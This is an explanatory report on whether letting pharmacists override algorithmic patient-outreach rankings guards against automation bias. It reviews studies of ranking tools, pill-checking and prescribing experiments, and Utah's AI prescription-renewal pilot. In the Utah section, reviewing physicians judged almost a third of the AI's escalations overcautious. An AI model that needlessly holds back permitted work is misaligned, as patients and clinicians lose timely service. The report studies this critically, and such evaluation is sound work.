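# Does letting clinicians override algorithmic patient-outreach rankings protect against automation bias in pharmacy care?

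## How does a ranking decide whom a pharmacist contacts, and where can staff override it?

In pharmacist outreach, pharmacists contact patients who have not asked for help, usually by telephone, to check how they are getting on with their medicines. The pharmacist may find that a patient never collected a new prescription, takes two drugs that interact, or came home from hospital with a list of medicines that differs from the family doctor's. Hospital pharmacists do similar work when they review inpatients' medicines. In both settings, pharmacists do not have time to check every patient, so pharmacy teams increasingly use software that scores every patient and lists them in order. Staff start at the top of this list, which is called an outreach ranking.

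Pharmacy Times' *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy Practice* (2026) describes a typical case in which software flags a patient as at high risk of poor blood-sugar control because the patient has just started insulin, refills it irregularly and has missed several appointments. The flag does not start treatment. A pharmacist reviews the record and decides what to do. Such software usually comes with the assurance that a person makes the final decision and can override the ranking. Being able to override it may not protect patients, however, because people who work with automated advice tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias.

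No published trial seems to have compared pharmacists who could override an outreach ranking with pharmacists who had to follow it, so the evidence comes from related settings. For example, pharmacists at Mayo Clinic and in Dublin use tools to choose which patients to review first, but those patients are already in hospital and don't need to be phoned.

### From the patient record to a score

The ranking starts with data the pharmacy, hospital or insurer holds electronically, such as prescriptions, refill dates, laboratory results and earlier admissions. Staff who work from the list can correct an error in a record, but they cannot add a kind of information that the software does not use. *Exploring hospital pharmacist perspectives on ethical considerations from automated patient prioritisation* (Clifford, Wall and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with twelve Scottish hospital pharmacists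 whose health board had not yet adopted an automated tool. One pharmacist pointed out that prescribing data will not include a medicine the doctor forgot to prescribe, and that this omission may put the patient at high risk. Another mentioned failing kidneys, which a score built only on prescriptions would miss.

Software can turn the data into a score in two ways. It can apply fixed rules, where people decide in advance which factors count and how much. Or it can use a learned model, whose weights a program has adjusted until the scores fit the known outcomes of past patients.

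*Optimizing Clinical Monitoring Tools to Enhance Patient Review by Pharmacists* (Schreier and Lovely, 2021) describes how inpatient pharmacists across Mayo Clinic's 19 hospitals use the Clinical Monitoring List, which has 116 fixed rules. Separate columns score anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), infections and kidney function. Another column, "needs review", includes drug levels in the blood and patients who could switch from an intravenous drug to a tablet.

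A pharmacist cannot change a rule during a shift, but pharmacists as a group did get rules changed. In a survey answered by 162 of 416 eligible pharmacists, respondents complained that the kidney column flagged patients whose kidneys worked fairly well, and the informatics team revised the rule to match the published guideline on acute kidney injury. Pharmacists' responses also revealed a rule that flagged an upcoming discharge only if the doctor had used a particular ordering process, which not every doctor did. Pharmacists using that column could therefore miss a patient who was about to go home, however carefully they read the screen.

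St James's Hospital in Dublin also uses fixed criteria, but a pharmacist applies them. In *Enhancing the clinical pharmacy service of a large teaching hospital*, Clarke, Colleran and colleagues (2023) built a tool with 25 criteria and three levels: Level 1 for highly complex or unstable patients, Level 2 for moderately complex ones and Level 3 for stable ones. The pharmacist reads the criteria and assigns a level, which the software then displays beside the patient's name. New admissions have no level until a pharmacist has seen them, yet they are often the patients a pharmacist most wants to see, because somebody has to compare the medicines they took at home with the hospital's chart. Outside hospitals, Vande Griend, Saseen and colleagues built a comparable score from 11 items in the health record to pick family-medicine patients for a pharmacist's medication review.

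*Machine learning model better identifies patients for pharmacist intervention* describes the learned model closest to actual outreach. The model predicts whether an outpatient will have an unplanned hospital admission within 90 days, so that pharmacists can consult remotely with those at highest risk. The data came from 9,797 patients of two medical groups in New York and Florida, with a mean age of 69. Inputs included recent admissions, earlier pharmacist consultations, spending on drugs, how regularly the patient took them, and the average income in the patient's zip code. The method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The 15% of patients whom the model scored highest had 0.285 admissions per patient over 90 days, compared with 0.120 in a group of the same size chosen by the older method of counting medicines.

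That result warrants caution. One author worked for RxLive, the company whose remote pharmacy service supplied the data, and another held shares in it during the research. The paper also counts 56% of the model's selections as true positives, which cannot mean that 56% were admitted to hospital if the group averaged 0.285 admissions per patient. The listed inputs include whether the patient died during the study period, which a pharmacy could not know when drawing up a call list. The comparison was also retrospective, so no pharmacist had the chance to accept or override the model's selections.

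Rule-based scores are easier to check before overriding than learned ones. A Mayo pharmacist who doubts a flag can find out which rule produced it and look up the laboratory value. A learned model combines dozens of facts into one number, including some that a pharmacist would not check. For example, two patients with the same medicines and history may rank differently because they live in different zip codes.

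Even an accurate risk score can be a poor guide to whom to call, because the patients most likely to go into hospital may not be the ones a call would help most. The trade magazine Drug Topics reported a randomised trial of 895 Medicare patients in home healthcare, 415 of whom received a technician's call to verify their medicines, a pharmacist's review and follow-up calls. Among lower-risk patients, those who received this service were less likely to be hospitalised within the next two months than those who didn't, but higher-risk patients saw no benefit. One trial in one kind of patient is not conclusive. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, ranking by risk would put the patients pharmacists can help least at the top of the list, and a pharmacist would be right to move some of them down even if the risk predictions were perfect.

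### Sorting, the cut-off and the screen

With a learned model, the software orders patients by predicted probability, but a tool with three levels leaves many patients tied. Some Dublin pharmacists said their tool did not help when most of their patients had the same level, because they then had to choose the order themselves.

The ranking then has a cut-off, below which patients get no call or do not appear at all. Staff time usually determines where it falls. In *Clinical pharmacist outreach to increase statin use for patients with cardiovascular disease*, a clinical pharmacist spent an average of 27.7 minutes per patient reading the chart, contacting the patient or both. At that pace, six hours of outreach cover 13 people. A pharmacist can work faster or stay late, but only a manager can move the cut-off much, by assigning more hours. The Scottish pharmacists expected an automated list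 to turn up more high-risk patients than they could review in a shift, which one called "an informed worry".

What the system shows staff limits what they can override. In *Exploring current approaches towards patient prioritisation for clinical pharmacy services*, Alshaikhmubarak, Keers and colleagues (2025) surveyed mental health organisations across the United Kingdom and found that 21 of the 55 that replied used a system to prioritise inpatients. One had a web page, refreshed every hour, that listed all the patients on a ward and highlighted each patient's risk factors. Others sent the pharmacy team automatic reports that named only the patients with a given risk factor. A pharmacist using the web page can question why a patient wasn't flagged, but one relying on the reports wouldn't see that patient's name.

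### Open and silent overrides

Staff can openly override a ranking in four ways. They can remove a patient, for instance because the doctor has already stopped the relevant drug. They can also add a patient the software left out, move one up the list, or postpone contact with one. Only adding a patient requires information from outside the list, such as a nurse's request or a relative's phone call.

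Real tools differ widely in how far they permit these moves. Mayo's list at first permitted none. A flag stayed on the screen after the pharmacist had dealt with it, so nobody could tell whether that day's review had been done. Schreier and Lovely's team had to build an override because the new record system lacked one. Pharmacists can now dismiss a rule for a patient or defer it to a date and time they choose. They liked the tidier screen, but those who tried the pilot version asked to see deferred rules again in case the patient's condition changed. Deferring a flag hides it, so if the patient gets worse in the meantime, the pharmacist's own override is the reason nobody looks. A deferral is also ambiguous evidence, because it may mean either that the pharmacist judged the flag wrong or that the flag was right and the work is done.

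In Dublin, staff can depart from the tool when they assign a patient's level and again when they choose the order of review. When a researcher applied the criteria to the reasons that pharmacists had written down, the resulting level matched the pharmacist's own in 84.7% of cases for entry-level staff and 66.5% for senior staff. Serious infection accounted for half of the senior pharmacists' disagreements. The criteria put every patient with a serious infection in Level 1, the top level, which would have included nearly everyone on the COVID-19 ward, but the pharmacist there spread patients over several levels. Pharmacists who departed from the order of review said that they had unfinished work from the day before, a request from a doctor or nurse, a patient whom no pharmacist had seen recently, or a new admission's medicines to check. None of this seems careless, since most of it reflects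 information that the levels do not contain.

Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues found a fully automated system in one British mental health service, where staff cannot change a patient's score. They can mark a lower-risk patient for follow-up in the daily report, but this does not change the official order. Even when staff have formal permission to use their own judgement, they may hesitate to do so. In another organisation, where staff sort patients into red, amber and green by hand, an interviewee thought junior pharmacists were "a little bit scared" to go beyond the written criteria, even when a patient worried them.

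All of these are visible acts, at least in principle. A silent override happens when nobody calls a patient who is on the list. The pharmacist may have read the record and decided against calling, skipped the patient to avoid a long and difficult conversation, or run out of time. Only the first two are decisions, but unless the software asks for a reason, all three look the same in the record.

Staff have the most control over the call itself. They choose what to ask, what to recommend and whether to try again if nobody answers. Patients can also decline what is offered. In the statin project, 22 of 35 eligible patients agreed to a prescription. How much is recorded afterwards depends on the record system, and it may be very little. Schreier and Lovely could not follow up the results of their 116 rules because Mayo's system does not keep a record of the flags that rules produce.

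### Automation bias and its two errors

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and, in *Automation bias*, described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

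Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output. For example, the software might rank a man near the top because he has not refilled his blood-pressure tablets for three months, although a note in his record says that his cardiologist stopped them. The pharmacist trusts the rank, does not open the note, and rings to urge him to take the tablets again. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt came. For example, a woman might leave hospital with a new anticoagulant, but the software ranks her 900th because her discharge letter reached the pharmacy as a scanned page that it cannot use. The pharmacist works down the list all week and does not read the letter in the inbox.

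In both examples, the machine's error becomes the pharmacist's error because the pharmacist had the means to notice it and did not use them. Without the letter in the inbox, the second example would be a failure of the data and the cut-off, and it would be unfair to call it automation bias. A missed patient or a needless call therefore does not by itself prove automation bias, because we also need to know what the pharmacist would have done without the ranking.

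*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that when a person's first decision agrees with the machine's advice, an observer cannot infer that the person relied on it. A pharmacist who calls the patient ranked 12th might have chosen the same patient from the record alone. Bias shows when a person decides correctly at first, sees wrong advice and changes the decision to follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-aided pathology, sets out a measure of this from an earlier review: the rate at which faulty output overturns an initially correct judgement.

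When researchers can't record people's decisions before they see an aid's advice, they can measure automation bias by comparing them with a group that works without the aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, had 80 students carry out simulated flight tasks, some with an automated monitor that announced events and some without. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students who had only their instruments. Both groups faced the same events, so the difference is the effect of the aid. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students gave more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68), so a system can cause strong automation bias and still be worth having overall.

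Studies of prescribing software also need to compare errors made with and without the software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing tasks, each containing one dangerous error. The students overlooked the error in 78% of scenarios when warning software was running but failed to warn them, and in 49% when there was no software, so only the difference of 29 percentage points counts against the software. The participants were students rather than pharmacists, and they dealt with alerts about single prescriptions rather than a ranked list of patients, but the same comparison applies to rankings.

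In ordinary work, a pharmacy team has no such benchmark, because everyone uses the list and nobody records whom they would have called without it. To get one, the team would need some form of blind review, in which pharmacists judge a sample of patients without seeing their scores or ranks.

### An invented example

No real service has published all the necessary figures, so the calculations use the invented service below. None of its figures comes from a study.

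A pharmacy team is responsible for 2,000 patients, 200 of whom would benefit from a call, though nobody knows which. The team has time for 100 calls, about 46 hours of work at the pace of the statin project. The software ranks all 2,000 patients and shows the top 150 on screen.

| Place in the ranking | Patients | Would benefit from a call | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 45 | Yes |
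| 101 to 150 | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| 151 to 2,000 | 1,850 | 140 | No |

If the team follows the order, it calls the patients ranked 1 to 100. A pharmacist who removes the patient at rank 30 frees a call for someone ranked between 101 and 150, and whether that is an improvement depends on the two patients. A pharmacist can call the patient at rank 900 only after hearing about her some other way.

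## Do pharmacists follow algorithmic advice that is wrong?

Permission to override a ranking helps only if the pharmacist notices that the ranking is wrong. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, pharmacists received wrong advice while checking filled prescriptions or reviewing doctors' orders, which are different tasks from patient outreach. Other experiments involved medical students, pathologists and physicians. Reports from everyday pharmacy work add little. Only 265 of the 1,733 papers reviewed in *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pharmacy* discussed risks to patients, and those described possible harms rather than actual ones.

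### Checking filled prescriptions

Pharmacists check that a filled bottle contains the prescribed drug before it leaves the pharmacy. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) simulated this check in an online task for 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist saw a photograph of the correct pill beside one of the filled bottle and accepted or rejected the bottle. They each checked 100 bottles with advice from an image-recognition model and 100 without it, and the order of the two sets was random.

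Fifteen of the pharmacists saw only a yes or no for whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other fifteen also saw a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the drugs the pill might be, so they could tell how certain its answer was.

The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images so that it got 21 out of 100 wrong, because otherwise there would have been too few errors to study. In three of those 21 cases, the bottle held the wrong drug and the model mistook it for another wrong drug, so the advice to reject the bottle was still right. The pharmacists therefore received 18 wrong recommendations, 16 to reject a correctly filled bottle and two to accept a misfilled one.

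The table gives the share of correct decisions. Without AI, there was no advice to group the bottles by, so the no-AI column repeats the averages for all correct fills and all misfills.

| What the AI advised | Bottles per 100 | Without AI | Plain verdict | Verdict with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill (right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a misfill (right) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
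| Reject a correct fill (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a misfill (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Automation bias was clearest when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correct fills. When the AI advised rejecting them, pharmacists accepted 86.2% if they saw a chart of its uncertainty and 81.2% if they saw only its verdict. They usually resisted the wrong advice, but it still led them into commission errors that they would not have made alone. They also took longer over these fills than over any others, averaging 7.61 seconds with the chart and 9.28 with only the verdict, so they don't seem to have clicked through without looking. In a real pharmacy, somebody would have to check the fill again after this kind of error, but it would not usually harm the patient.

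The pharmacists saw different images with and without AI, which weakens the comparison. For the wrong-advice trials, the researchers used images that the model had actually got wrong. If people also find those pills hard to recognise, accuracy would have dropped even without bad advice.

A follow-up by much of the same team suggests that this isn't the explanation. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists did the same kind of task. In one part, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Two of the published counts for this part look swapped, because they don't fit the number of trials in the design. If they are, then before seeing any advice the pharmacists accepted 96.4% of the correct fills that the AI misjudged (769 of 798) and 96.5% of those it judged correctly.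 The pills that the AI misjudged were apparently no harder for people, so the fall in accuracy in the first experiment probably does come from the advice.

Lester and colleagues also conclude that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists against advice to accept a misfill. Pharmacists caught 83.3% of such misfills with the chart and 76.7% with the plain verdict, but this is weak evidence. Each pharmacist saw only two of these bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions, and the groups got 25 and 23 right. Changing two decisions could have erased the gap. A rough 95% confidence interval around 23 out of 30 runs from 59% to 88%, which includes both the other group's result and the 81.2% of misfills that pharmacists caught without AI. Both groups also saw the same two bottles, so one unusually easy or difficult pill could have shifted the result. We can't tell from this whether false reassurance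 makes pharmacists miss more misfills.

Despite the wrong advice, overall accuracy rose from 91.3% without AI to 93.1% with the chart and 94.2% with the plain verdict. Accuracy rose because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. Per 100 bottles, the plain verdict added about five correct decisions among the 82 where the advice was right and lost about two among the 18 where it was wrong. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would see the net gain of nearly three but not the two lost decisions.

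The two displays are easier to compare on correct fills, where each group made 240 decisions against wrong advice. With the plain verdict, pharmacists accepted 99.2% of correct fills when the AI agreed and 81.2% when it objected, a gap of 18 percentage points. With the chart, the gap was only about 8 points. The chart seems to have reduced the influence of the advice on these bottles, whether the advice was right or wrong. Pharmacists who saw the chart still used good advice about misfills, catching 96.1% of those the AI told them to reject, against 91.8% with the plain verdict. In a pharmacy, that gain could well justify some unnecessary second checks. However, the groups were small, and the pharmacists who saw the plain verdict were about seven years older on average. The paper doesn't report how well each group did without AI, so part of the difference may come from the pharmacists rather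 than the displays.

### Warnings about prescriptions

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues found much stronger effects, but its participants were medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine invented cases. The software gave accurate warnings in three cases, wrong warnings in three and no warnings in the other three. When the warnings were wrong, the software did not warn about the one dangerous drug on the list and warned against a safe one.

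Wrong warnings raised both types of error:

| Type of error | No software | Accurate warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission: left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students made these commission errors even though they could override any warning by giving a reason instead of removing the drug. Each warning linked to the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference where they could check whether it was justified. The researchers had also told them that warnings were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check. In nearly two-thirds of the cases with a false warning, the students still left out a drug that the patient needed. Many of those who did override a false warning wrote that the handbook listed no such problem, so they had evidently checked it.

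The rise in omission errors is harder to interpret. Whenever the software missed a real danger, it also gave a false warning, so students who removed the drug it flagged may have thought they were done. Fewer might have been misled if the software had given no warning at all. In the cases without software, the researchers also advised students to use the handbook to look for errors, which may have made them more careful than usual and widened the difference.

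Neither interruptions nor longer cases with more drugs made a measurable difference to automation bias. Workload may still matter, because the longer cases may not have been hard enough to show its effect. Even without software, they did not significantly raise the number of missed dangers.

A false alarm raised commission errors by 57 percentage points among these students and by 8 to 13 points among Lester and colleagues' pharmacists. Experience may explain some of the gap, since more than half of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. Checking was also easier for the pharmacists, who had both photographs in front of them, than for the students, who had to open a reference and read it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes earlier research in which people deferred more to a machine's output when it was harder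 to verify. It also cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals did worse with wrong AI advice than with none.

### Advice from language models

Language models can explain their advice to a pharmacist, and they write fluently whether or not their reasons are sound. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that this could make wrong advice more persuasive, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Recent trials do show how some clinicians respond to a language model's mistakes.

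*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to pharmacy practice. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital retrospectively reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other used the language model Qwen3-14B, which described any problem it found and quoted the drug's package insert as evidence. Senior pharmacists had separately judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate, usually because the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis.

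The model flagged all 62 and raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the false alarms and accepted five. Accepting a third of them is worrying, but the figure comes from 15 cases and two people. Those five were the only appropriate prescriptions they rejected with the model's help, compared with nine when working alone. Some of their mistakes with the model may therefore have replaced mistakes they would have made without it.

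Working alone, the pharmacists found 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions. With the model, they found 98% and took about half as long per prescription. But the model flagged every inappropriate prescription, so pharmacists using it never faced a dangerous drug without a warning, as Lyell and colleagues' students did. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may stop looking carefully at prescriptions without a flag, and their results don't rule this out.

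Evidence from physicians is harder to interpret. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed each case, then tried again after seeing a language model's response and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the researchers classed the response as biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing the reasoning did not help. This result combines physicians who were misled with those whose answers didn't change, some of whom may have resisted the biased response. The odds ratio is about 46, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800, so the size of the effect is practically unknown.

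Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well by itself. A pharmacist who ignored every ranking would avoid automation bias but would also lose the benefit of the accurate rankings.

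### A score instead of a verdict

The pharmacists and students in these experiments mostly had to accept or reject a specific claim, such as "this is the wrong pill". With a ranking, the pharmacist instead sees that one patient scored 0.41 and another 0.12, or just that one comes before the other, and can take such a number partly into account.

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* gives an example of this partial influence. Twenty-eight pathology specialists, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a real model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

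The researchers fitted an equation to the 560 estimates that the specialists made with AI:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The specialists thus gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. On a second measure, they moved on average about halfway towards it, so someone who first said 20% and then saw 40% from the AI would typically finish near 30%. The AI's estimate influenced specialists less when it was worse than their own, but it still had some effect. It had more influence when a ten-second countdown was running, and less influence on more experienced specialists.

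Whether such a shift does harm depends on where the cut-off is. The researchers used 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates (about 7%), a specialist followed the AI's advice from the correct side of this cut-off to the wrong side. In another 29, a specialist moved from the wrong side to the correct side after seeing the AI's estimate. The 7% understates how often specialists gave way to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the AI was right. But no group repeated the task without AI, and people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway. On average, estimates were closer to the truth with AI, with or without the countdown.

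The experiment can't settle whether a number influences judgements more than a yes-or-no verdict does, because no group saw a verdict. It does suggest that a number has a different effect, shifting most judgements a little and overturning only those near the cut-off. The paper cites an earlier study that is closer to patient outreach, because general practitioners were estimating patients' risk of cancer. They moved their estimates 54% of the way towards the algorithm's figure.

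Graded advice can also sharply reduce accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers wrote the suggested ratings themselves but presented them as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These effects are far worse than any in the pathology experiment, so the form of the advice can't be the only factor. An early run of correct answers may matter at least as much, and a pharmacy team could easily see one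 in the first weeks with a new ranking.

If pharmacists treat risk scores as the pathologists treated the AI's estimates, much of the scores' influence will be hard to see. A pharmacist who would otherwise have judged a patient's risk just high enough for a call sees a low score, becomes a little less worried and doesn't call. She has used her own judgement, so she doesn't feel that she obeyed the score, and an observer wouldn't see her consider an override and reject it.

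### What pharmacists expect

Scottish hospital pharmacists anticipated some of these problems in two focus groups that Clifford and colleagues held in October 2024. The researchers separated senior and junior staff so that people would speak freely, and showed both groups an example of what an automated tool might display. No tool was in use yet, so the participants were predicting what would happen.

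One advanced pharmacist worried that colleagues who relied on the tool, from the newly qualified upwards, "perhaps are not going to use their clinical judgement". A junior pharmacist expected to lose some autonomy because the display would direct them to the red patients and away from the green ones. Both were concerned mainly that the tool would determine which patients pharmacists looked at, rather than that it would get a single score wrong.

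Others welcomed that because they thought a computed order would be fairer than the present arrangement, in which pharmacists spend time on patients who turn out not to need them. One said it would "take a bit of the subjectivity out". To prevent over-reliance, the group suggested explaining during training and induction that the tool supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it. Lyell and colleagues had given their students much the same message just before the task, and most still followed the false warnings. Qualified pharmacists may well do better than students, but their own confidence isn't evidence of this.

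### How choosing patients differs

A pharmacist can check whether a filled bottle contains the right drug in a few seconds by comparing two photographs, but there is no such check for a patient's rank. Whether a patient would benefit from a call depends on what the pharmacist finds in the record, what the patient says and what happens in the following months. In the statin project, reading the chart and contacting the patient took nearly half an hour. If people defer more to advice that is hard to verify, a ranking should produce more automation bias than the pill experiment did.

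Pharmacists working from an outreach ranking also get less feedback on its mistakes than the pharmacists Kim and colleagues studied, who were told after every bottle whether they and the AI had been right. Their trust changed by an average of 15.8 points on a 100-point scale after the AI made a mistake, and by 3.0 after it was right. The published analysis doesn't cover whether they then followed the advice less, but the feedback gave them a reason to be wary. Pharmacists making outreach calls find out that some calls were needless, but they almost never hear about a patient who needed a call and didn't get one.

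A high rank is also weaker advice than "reject this bottle". In the invented service, 55 of the first 100 patients would not benefit from a call, even though the ranking is much better than chance, so pharmacists would see false alarms every day. They might become more sceptical than the participants in these experiments, or decide that questioning individual ranks is pointless and work down the list.

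Commission errors are easier to catch in outreach, because the pharmacist talks to the patient before anything happens. The man whose cardiologist stopped his blood-pressure tablets can say so on the phone. The call takes time that could have gone to another patient, but he probably won't restart the tablets. Omission errors are harder to catch because the pharmacist never calls the patient. The closest equivalent in Lester and colleagues' experiment is a misfilled bottle that the AI's advice was to accept, and each pharmacist saw only two of those. Even then, the pharmacist could see the bottle on the screen, whereas a patient ranked 900th doesn't appear there.

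## How often do staff accept or override what an algorithm proposes?

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a working pharmacy team doesn't know which advice is wrong, so it can count how often staff follow the software (the acceptance rate) much more easily than how often they follow wrong advice. No published study seems to have measured the acceptance rate for an outreach ranking. The nearest figures, from pharmacists judging medication warnings, physicians approving prescription renewals and prescribers answering alerts, range from about 4% to 91%. Much of that spread probably reflects what the reviewer saw first and how much work it took to disagree.

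### Pharmacists and medication-risk software

FeelBetter is commercial software that ranks older patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission in the next three months. It also lists warnings about each patient's medicines, with suggested changes. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two research pharmacists reviewed its high-priority warnings for 200 patients, half drawn at random from the top 5% of the ranking and half from the middle. They judged 1,151 of the 1,290 warnings (89.2%) correct.

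The pharmacists saw each warning on the software's own screen before judging it. The screen also showed the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and visits. They checked their judgements against guidelines and drug references. However, the data were several years old, so agreeing with a warning did not commit anyone to phoning a doctor or changing a drug. The company funded the work, and its grant paid part of both pharmacists' salaries.

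The two pharmacists disagreed on only one warning, though they needed a physician's help with six more. Either the warnings were easy to judge, or the pharmacists leaned the same way because they had the same background and saw the same screen.

Dosage warnings were also wrong more often than the average warning. They made up about 13% of all warnings but at least 32% of the wrong ones. At least a quarter of dosage warnings were therefore wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. A pharmacist who judged the software by its average accuracy would trust its dosage warnings too much.

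These reviewers were pharmacists, and the software was similar to an outreach-ranking tool, but nobody asked them whether the patients in the top 5% belonged there. A pharmacist could agree with every warning about a patient and still think that someone ranked much lower needed the call more.

In Liu and colleagues' Shanghai prescription review, the two junior pharmacists accepted 66 of the language model's 77 flags, or 86%.

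The Dublin study is closer to outreach because it dealt with which patients to prioritize, but its agreement figures aren't acceptance rates. The pharmacists assigned each patient's level themselves, so they had no proposal to accept.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The most discussed acceptance rates of 2026 come from a pilot that the company Doctronic has been running in Utah since January. An AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. It questions the patient and then either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a licensed physician must approve every renewal in the first phase before it reaches a pharmacy. These physicians review one prescription at a time, while a pharmacist doing outreach works from a ranked list, but both see the machine's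 proposal before forming a view.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

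The two agreement rates have different denominators. The table converts them to a common one.

| What the AI did | Cases per 100 | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Escalated to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| All cases | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. When they disagreed, they more often thought it too cautious than too ready to renew prescriptions. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response. The state's policy office welcomed the caution and saw no urgent need to reduce it.

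Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of the AI's recommendations for which at least one of two physicians found renewal appropriate. The second physician looked at a case when the first asked for more information. This procedure could only raise the rate, since the second physician could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but the account describes no second look at renewals the first had approved.

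The extra reviews show that physicians differ. The rise from 91% to 97% means the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, goes further and claims, without giving figures, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If two physicians judged only the disputed cases, their answers would be weak evidence of how often physicians agree in general.

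The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases. The state has started an independent evaluation.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 91% would not measure how often the AI was right, even with independent reviewers and thousands of cases, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a hospital stopped a woman's blood-pressure tablets last month because her kidneys were failing, but her pharmacy record still lists the prescription as active and she doesn't mention the hospital stay. The AI wrongly recommends renewal, a careful physician reading the same information agrees, and the case counts towards the 91%.

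The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how this could happen. A dispensing record lists what the patient collected. Unlike a full health record, it does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, allergies or the discharge summary showing that a doctor had stopped a drug. Physicians could ask for missing information, and did so for 9% of the proposed renewals, but they first had to suspect that something was missing.

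The memorandum argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no more than this. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and most American states let pharmacists give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The pilot also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. These points are reasonable, and they may mean that the pilot is no riskier than what patients already get, but they don't show how many of the agreed renewals were correct. The memorandum concedes that up-to-date information matters most for long-term conditions.

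The state's safety evidence has the same gap. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed, and that no rating went above "minor-to-moderate risk". If the AI and the physician made the same mistake, they didn't disagree, so the mistake wasn't rated. The office had received no reports of serious harm by then, but thought it was too early for firm conclusions about performance.

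The Utah Department of Commerce still invited the medical licensing board to use agreement rates in evaluating the system, which must prove consistently safe before it moves to a phase where physicians review prescriptions only after they go out. To find out whether the AI is accurate, reviewers would have to assess a sample of cases blind, using the full health record, or track what happened to the patients.

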